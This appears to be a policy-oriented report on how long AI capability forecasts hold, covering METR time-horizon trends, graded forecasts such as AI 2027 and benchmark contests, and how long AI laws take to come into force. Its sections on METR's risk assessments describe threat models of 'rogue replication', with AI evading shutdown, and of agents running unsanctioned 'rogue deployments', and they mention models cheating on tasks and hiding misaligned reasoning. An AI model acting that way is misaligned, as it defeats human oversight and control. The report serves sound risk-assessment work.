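A forecast can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about the capability that a policy is meant to address. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, so that a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and it expects task horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For some kinds of work, task length may not be the right scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of jobs, in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it.

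METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

The best figures on real work come from AI companies, which choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

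As a rough illustration, we can draw METR's S-curve through each month's two figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% task horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but this estimate is weak because it is far below the task lengths in the data.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart implied. The size of the gap is large, since a working week is about 18 times 2.2 hours, but part of it may come from a difference in units. METR measures a task by the hours it takes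 a capable newcomer, who can need many times as long as an insider. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a two-hour task there could be a much longer one on METR's scale. Different units cannot explain a gap that keeps widening, but seven months of estimates from one company are too few to show that the gap will keep widening.

Which measure an official should use depends on how much a failure matters. A company that wants to replace staff needs reliable performance on its own messy work, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide there. An attacker who can try a break-in hundreds of times needs only one success. Lewis similarly argues that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative.

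### The shorter of two horizons

A decision that relies on later measurements can use a forecast only until the trend or the measure fails, whichever comes first. The limit set by the measure is easy to estimate. Let $C$ be the highest value that a suite can measure, $h_0$ the present task horizon, $D$ the expected doubling time, and $R$ the tolerance as a multiple. To notice that progress has exceeded the forecast by a factor of $R$, testers must be able to measure $R$ times the predicted value, which is possible until

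$$t_{\text{measure}} = D\,\log_2\frac{C}{R\,h_0}$$

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was released in November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes. If that doubles every 122 days, the middle estimate, the forecast reaches a ceiling of 16 hours after 193 days, in early June 2026. METR posted its warning on 8 May. An underestimate by a factor of two would have been detectable for only the first 71 days, and one by a factor of four would have been undetectable from the first day, although the trend alone gave a forecast horizon of 2.3 years at that tolerance.

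Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but doubling their length keeps the measure useful for only one more doubling time, about four months here. They are also expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single 100-hour task would take some 400 hours of skilled work. If this rate of progress continued, an agency that wanted to follow the best models for five years would eventually need tasks that take one person about 85 working years.

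The licensing ministry needs much less, because it only has to know whether a model is above or below 40 hours. It could check this for years using a suite with plenty of accurately timed tasks between about 10 and 160 hours, however capable the best models became, as long as the tasks stayed out of training data and the ministry didn't change them.

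## How long past AI forecasts held

The formulas for noise and trend breaks gave forecast horizons from a few months to several years, depending on values that nobody has measured well. Forecasts that have already come due offer a separate check, and most of them covered periods of five months to five years. Longer-range forecasts come mainly from surveys, whose answers change a good deal from year to year.

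### METR's trend after one year

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the newest model on the chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose task horizon is 60 minutes on the January 2026 suite. The table compares METR's later estimates with forecasts an analyst could have made by starting from that horizon and assuming it doubles every 207 days. It also includes forecasts that assume doubling every 143 days, the faster rate from models since 2024.

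| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's estimate | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 minutes | 104 minutes (too low by a factor of 2.1) | 133 minutes (1.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 minutes | 150 minutes (2.1) | 225 minutes (1.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours (3.8) | 5.4 hours (2.2) |

After five months, the slower forecast would have been useless to the licensing ministry, which can tolerate an underestimate by a factor of 1.9. Whether the forecast had also missed by a factor of two by then depends on the task suite. On the original tasks, Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes, and GPT-5's was 138 minutes. An analyst using those tasks would have forecast 87 minutes for GPT-5, which is too low by a factor of only 1.6. METR's correction of March 2026, which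 cut recent estimates by up to 20%, could also bring the misses for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 back under a factor of two, but not the miss for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast therefore took somewhere between 5 and 12 months to miss by a factor of two. It missed by a factor of four soon afterwards, in the spring of 2026, when METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and the forecast was just under four hours.

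The starting point matters a great deal over so short a period. Had the analyst waited two months and started from o3, at 121 minutes on the new suite, the same 207-day rate would have given 5.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is too low by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.8. (The 207-day rate itself comes from a revision of the paper that includes o3, but the original "approximately seven months" gives nearly the same forecasts.)

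The faster rate, in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence, did much better than the long-run rate but was still too slow. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the task horizon doubled about every 97 days. If yearly surprises had a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, as the earlier worked example assumed, an error as large as the last one in the table would occur in about one in a hundred forecasts. With a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings, it would occur in about one in five. However, the table's three rows count as only one test because they share a starting point and a slope.

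The forecast date for a horizon of one working month has not yet arrived, but the paper's revision has already moved it earlier, from between late 2028 and early 2031 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the horizon doubled every 97 days, it would reach that length around February 2027. This is well before either range begins and close to the early date that Kwa and colleagues gave for a continuation of the 2024–25 trend.

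### AI 2027 after nine months

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction on most counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He also said its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and a forecast set at the median will be too early about half the time even if it is perfectly calibrated.

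The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, the team estimated the pace of progress relative to the forecast, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The average across categories was about 0.65. Individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which the team considers less informative about capability.

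Some of the misses were large for such a short lead time. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Growth in METR's 80% task horizon closely matched the team's April 2025 model, which allowed for growth faster than exponential. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from that model. But the graph the team published contained an error, and actual growth was only 0.66 times the pace it showed, so anyone who planned from the graph would have expected too much progress.

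*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, rated the scenario more favorably than its own authors did, judging progress to be about one month behind. The blog Second Thoughts was more critical, arguing that the most important quantity in the scenario is uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the authors' own grade for uplift was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, the scenario's starting point. They thought the forecast had uplift rising at about the right rate but had set it too high throughout.

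That is a fair defence of the slope, but it doesn't help someone whose policy depends on the level. It also shows how poorly anyone had measured uplift. Lifland called the figure an educated guess. The two best-known measurements gave opposite results. METR's randomised trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding output.

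The authors also use the grade to make a separate forecast. If everything continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Assuming a constant pace is again an extrapolation, this time from nine months of data.

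### Benchmark contests about a year ahead

The best-documented failure came earlier. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group built MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. They gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first round with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

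When the forecasts were made, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on resistance to deliberately misleading images, but the forecasters had given both outcomes a reasonable probability.

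For MATH, the forecasters had predicted a little over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early, on the day the 2022 question closed, raising the best score from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been an overestimate. The measured time until a forecast fails can therefore depend on a single model release and on the question's closing date.

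Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the miss on MMLU. For MATH, he thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if he could have entered any distribution. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group's 75th percentile for 2026 was about where the score already stood in 2022.

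A commenter on Steinhardt's post offered a better explanation, which was that researchers had published MATH results for hardly any models when the contest opened, so forecasters had no trend to extend. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Very low scores on new benchmarks can jump like this, so forecasts for them need much wider ranges than forecasts for tests with several years of results.

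The second round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, graded forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023, this time including his own. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his distribution for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters gave a range that included the MATH result but again missed badly on MMLU, despite having an extra month of information.

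Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had named most sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Another technique added about ten points on MATH, but it did not count because its developers had used data that the question's rules excluded.

In the newest contest, 421 people answered a survey around the end of 2024 that asked them to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. A miss of ten percentage points is a bigger error near 90% than near 50%, so the table below also compares the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. The last column is an illustrative calculation.

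| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2021 to 2022) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low by a factor of 7.0 |
| MMLU (2021 to 2022) | not given | 57.1% | about 68% | too low by 1.6 |
| FrontierMath (2025) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| OSWorld, computer use (2025) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low by 1.8 |
| Cybench, hacking contests (2025) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low by 2.8 |
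| SWE-bench Verified (2025) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too high by 1.7 |

Some benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems scored on a different scale, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

The largest error was an underestimate of AI's hacking ability, the area where underestimates are most dangerous. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that many of them did not extend the existing trend and also expected companies not to publicize high scores. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions could explain the gap, but OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible.

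The forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the gap, but even with the correct one, a forecaster who assumed two- to threefold growth would have fallen well short of the actual 4.8-fold growth. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author took part, reports the same pattern in one person's answers, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

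The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. The median chances of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose from low to medium. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April, so nobody could score that forecast, and a regulator could not have applied a rule tied to that rating.

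### Two to three years ahead

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts, debated them and revised them. Some were specialists, and the rest were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI on all four main test results.

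| Outcome | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' record is poor but not absurd, because events with a probability of 9% do happen and these four outcomes share causes. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%. Their forecasts were worse before the discussion stage, when, as Steinhardt notes, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above the score that Minerva had just reached.

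The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the groups' median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So a general reluctance to believe in rapid change doesn't explain the errors on AI, and adding a fixed amount of optimism to every technology forecast wouldn't correct them.

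Across all the resolved questions in this tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours these algorithms. The result still suggests that an official who finds a trend forecast too crude should ask for evidence before replacing it with expert opinion.

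In another tournament, accuracy did not clearly decline with lead time. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The Metaculus crowd beat chance only narrowly, and Prieto found no strong evidence that it did worse at about two years than at under one. This is weak support for long forecasts, because accuracy barely above chance at one year has little room to fall by the second, and the most distant questions had not yet come due.

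Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would match human abilities by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sorts the essay's major predictions into three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade. The predictions rated "on track" have not come due, so a single late surprise could still change those verdicts. The scorecard states in advance which evidence would reverse each verdict.

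### Five years and beyond

Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* is one of the few five-year AI forecasts with a good reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. People also remember the post because it turned out well. Many other people published predictions about AI in 2021, and nobody has graded a random sample of them.

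The "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, is a better test of method. It used the brain as a guide to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI with human-level abilities. According to Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

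At those two rates, the estimate of efficiency falls behind by a factor of 2.3 every year. The error exceeds a factor of two after 10 months and a factor of ten in less than three years, even if the other inputs are accurate. Cotra had taken the rate mainly from one study of an old image-recognition network, and researchers had already found most of the easy gains in image recognition. The forecast failed on the input she had said she was least sure of, because the range she allowed for it was too narrow.

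The evidence on long-range forecasts outside AI is also thin. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found few that could be scored fairly, because most were vague or gave no probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) had unusually good data from experts who made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, where accuracy also fell faster with lead time. Countries' nuclear status and borders rarely change, so they are much easier to predict than AI. The technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied are a closer comparison. Trend forecasts for those technologies often held for a decade, but the technologies improved much more slowly than AI.

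### Dates that keep moving

Most long-range AI forecasts give dates for human-level AI, and only the earliest of those dates have passed, but we can still check how stable the forecasts are. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys only a year apart. Because those medians differ by 13 years, at least one must be wrong by six and a half years or more. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of the question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, similar to the 13-year change between the surveys.

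Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025. But by July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system, around two years later than that implies. The *AI 2027* forecasters pushed their dates back over the course of 2025. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

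Kokotajlo (2026) gave METR's new suite and the latest models as the main reasons. His estimate of the current doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the task horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That last change is a judgement about what the measure means, so even a careful fit of the trend could not have predicted it. A further update in the summer moved AI Futures Project's dates only slightly earlier.

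Revising a forecast is better than never revising it, but when a median moves by a year and a half within one quarter, an official shouldn't treat the difference between 2028 and 2029 as meaningful. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel shows that informed people still disagree widely. Assuming that general AI arrives before 2100, and using a demanding definition of it, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

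### Estimating a typical time-to-failure

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. Only eight of the forecasts above looked about a year ahead and have published numbers: the six in the benchmark table, RE-Bench, and METR's long-run trend started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By a rough calculation, three of the eight (MATH, Cybench and METR's trend) missed by more than a factor of two, measured in odds for the benchmarks and in hours for the trend.

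If forecasts fail at a constant rate, three failures in eight within a year would mean that half fail within about 18 months. But with a sample of only eight, the 95% interval for the one-year failure rate runs from 9% to 76%, so half could fail within anywhere from six months to almost eight years. A constant rate is also doubtful, because errors accumulate and a forecast is less likely to fail in its first month than in its twelfth.

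Even that interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the eight forecasts were independent. Five of them come from the same respondents in the same year, two more come from one contest in 2021, and METR's trend covers most of the same months as the five. The superforecasters' misses in the longer tournament add little independent evidence, since two of their four AI questions used MATH and MMLU again. The forecasts cover perhaps two or three separate episodes: the jump in language models in 2022, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and the calmer year in between, when Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts held.

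The choice of cases also biases the record. Contest organisers pick benchmarks that look interesting, often new ones with low scores and room to jump. Forecasters are more likely to grade their own predictions when the result is respectable. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

Because forecast errors cluster, a ministry that relies on separate forecasts for mathematics, coding and hacking spreads its risk less than it might believe. In the summer of 2022, forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH usually underestimated it on MMLU too. The ministry should expect its forecasts to fail together, within the same few months, and probably just after a new training method has pushed progress above the old trend lines.

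## Risk assessments that state how long they hold

An official who expects a forecast to fail needs to know when to stop using it. METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came closest to providing that date, because its conclusion covered the next six months. Most safety tests assess one model at one time, but METR also tried to put an upper limit on how capable a model OpenAI might build by the following spring, because a company can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it.

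METR considered two dangers. The first was AI that lets AI researchers work more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off an explosive rise in capability. The second was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons or sabotage inside AI companies.

### How METR calculated the bound

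METR first checked that the model fitted the existing trend. Its task horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This result lay between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. METR then projected the trend forward:

1. It resampled its task data many times. Each resample $b$ gave a doubling time $D_b$ for OpenAI's models and a task horizon $h_b$ for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
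2. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. It extended each pair along its own exponential. With $t$ in days since the model's release, this amounts to

$$h_b(t) = h_b \times 2^{(t+60)/D_b}$$

4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of these projections.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other extrapolations of the same trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as a looser ceiling.

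The bound allowed for very fast growth. OpenAI's task horizon would have had to double about every nine weeks to rise from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to the bound by mid-April. Much of this margin came from uncertainty about the starting point. The table gives illustrative times until a model reaches 20 hours, starting either from the central estimate or from the top of METR's interval (5 hours 50 minutes) with the 60 extra days.

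| Doubling time | From the central estimate | From the top of the interval, 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 20 months | 10 months |
| 122 days | 12 months | 5 months |
| 89 days | 8 months | 3 months |

Six months is a cautious period for most of these combinations, but it is too long if the model was already near the top of the interval and progress was fast.

METR judged that even a task horizon of 20 hours would be too low for either danger. Such a model would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it, and more than a fifth of the time on many day-long tasks. For the first danger, METR also argued that the need to check code limits the speed-up. If AI writes code instantly but people still need a fraction $r$ of the original writing time to review and understand it, they can work at most $1/r$ times as fast.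 METR thought $r$ was probably above one tenth in at least some areas, which would rule out a tenfold speed-up there unless people stop checking.

METR also treated benchmark results as an upper limit on real-world ability. Earlier AI agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Later company data support this assumption. According to Naam, models at Google succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes, while benchmark-based estimates of that task length were 41 times as long. Different ways of timing tasks may explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

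### What the bound depended on

The 97.5th percentile reflects only the uncertainty in METR's data, and leaves a 2.5% risk of exceeding the bound if the trend holds. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. At the illustrative rate of one break every seven years, the chance of a break within six months is about 7%, though not every break would push OpenAI's models above the bound in that period. METR did not define how large an increase in computing power would count as especially large, so nobody could say exactly when the assessment had stopped applying.

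The assessment also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. Readers therefore cannot check some of the conditions that the six-month period depends on. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not lead it to change its conclusions.

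The starting estimate of the model's task horizon depended on how METR scored the tests. Removing seven faulty tasks would have raised it by 28%, and also counting cheating as success would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Raising the projection in the same proportion gives a bound of about 26 hours, so the 20-hour ceiling didn't cover every scoring method that METR tried. METR had good reasons not to make these changes. The cheating was unambiguous, and METR had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, so removing them would bias the estimate upward.

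METR had published forward projections for only about eight months by then, long enough for one six-month projection to reach its target date. METR warned that the trend might be less informative than it hoped.

### What happened by spring 2026

OpenAI's measured models appear to have stayed well below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours, second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In June, after the six months had ended, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure, as it had for the bound. GPT-5.4, which METR added to its results in April, is therefore unlikely to have exceeded the bound under that rule.

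However, this check is incomplete because METR's tracker has no task horizon for GPT-5.5 and covers only public models, while the bound concerned anything OpenAI might develop. METR also did not consider its June figure robust, and gave a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.

METR also changed its task suite in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the bound rose by the same percentage, it would be about 21 hours on the new scale and harder to exceed, though other models' estimates changed by different amounts. OpenAI's measured models stay below the bound on either scale.

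Anthropic's models came much closer. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours on 20 February, then lowered the estimate to about 12 on 3 March after correcting an error. If the original bound had applied to Anthropic, the first estimate would have exceeded it and the corrected one would not. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated at least 16 hours, which exceeds the original bound but may or may not exceed the converted one.

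METR calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and made no claim about Anthropic's, so Claude Mythos Preview did not refute the forecast. But a government that treated the bound as a limit on the whole industry could have been wrong within four months. A regulator responsible for several companies needs a bound on the best model from any of them, which has to be higher because any one company might make an unexpected advance.

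A single success is weak evidence that the method works. If the 97.5th percentile were accurate, the outcome would exceed it about once in 40 forecasts. A much worse method, whose bounds failed one time in four, would still pass a single test 75% of the time. The result does show that METR did not set its bound too low for OpenAI's measured models on this occasion, which would have been the most serious error for safety.

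The conclusion about danger is separate from the number. During the six months, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Starting one is less demanding than the rogue replication METR had considered in November, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier assessment. But it shows that a risk can become more pressing while a forecast about a more extreme version of it still holds.

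As far as public evidence shows, the tenfold speed-up had still not arrived a year later. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The index's pace is a different measure from the speed of individual researchers, but 1.9 is far below ten. So METR's judgement may have held for longer than six months because the danger level was far above the forecast, even if the forecast was imprecise.

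### How long other test results last

Three months before the Codex-Max report, METR limited its GPT-5 assessment by the size of later improvements instead of by a date. The conclusion covered further development as long as capability rose no more than it had from o3 to GPT-5 and neither the model's design nor what it could access changed in an important way. METR later called this approach circular. A company planning its next six months needs to know how much its models will improve, and a conclusion that holds only for small improvements doesn't provide that information.

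The limit was also short in calendar time. On the January 2026 tasks, the task horizon grew from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, an increase that would take about 100 days if the horizon doubled every 122 days. In the Codex-Max report, METR said it would define future limits by inputs such as calendar time or computing power.

AI companies had used both kinds of input in their early safety frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included tests whenever effective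 compute more than doubled. These figures show how long the companies once expected a test result to last. All three have since rewritten their frameworks, so the figures no longer apply.

Developers who retest at set intervals rely on the old result being good enough until the next test. If the task horizon doubles every 122 days, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. If it doubles every 89 days, the factors are 2.0 and 4.1. Anthropic moved from three months to six in its October 2024 revision, so its tests needed a larger safety margin just as measured progress was speeding up. Intervals based on computing power avoid some of this problem, since they shorten when companies scale up faster. They can still miss improvements from letting a finished model work longer on each question.

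METR's assessments in 2026 put less weight on extrapolation to a fixed date. The Frontier Risk Report described the companies as they were between 16 February and 16 March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released a new model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also by METR, lists a second round that ran from August to October, about six months after the first. According to the same list, METR published its next report on an OpenAI model after the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 26 June 2026, more than five weeks after the earlier six-month period had ended.

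Even a judgement about the present can depend on a forecast. METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, so it relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In November 2025, METR had used a measurement to check the trend before extending it. Using the trend to interpret a measurement, as METR was doing by June, makes an unexpected jump harder to detect.

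In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 by asking whether it would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions concern the present or recent past. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model's system card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that METR put it at around two about six weeks later. The figures are consistent, but an official who had planned around 1.5 would have had to revise the plan within weeks.

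Access to company data makes such assessments better informed, but they can still be hard for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If the task horizon of the best models doubled every 122 days, it would have grown 1.9-fold in that time.

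## What to do when a policy must last longer than its forecast

A parliament cannot rewrite a law as often as an AI company can retest its models, which may be every few months. A policy's *decision span* is the time needed to make it and bring it into force, plus the time it must then keep working. A single forecast can support the policy throughout this span only if the forecast's horizon is at least as long. For most tolerances, the AI forecasts examined so far have horizons of a few months to about two years. Several recent AI laws need nearly two years just to come into force.

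### How long AI laws take

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023, and it took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, are taking much longer. The European Commission proposed them in April 2021, and an amending law has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

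New York's RAISE Act makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety information and report incidents. The bill was introduced on 27 March 2025 (BillTrack50, *NY S06953*, 2025). The governor signed the final version exactly a year later, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

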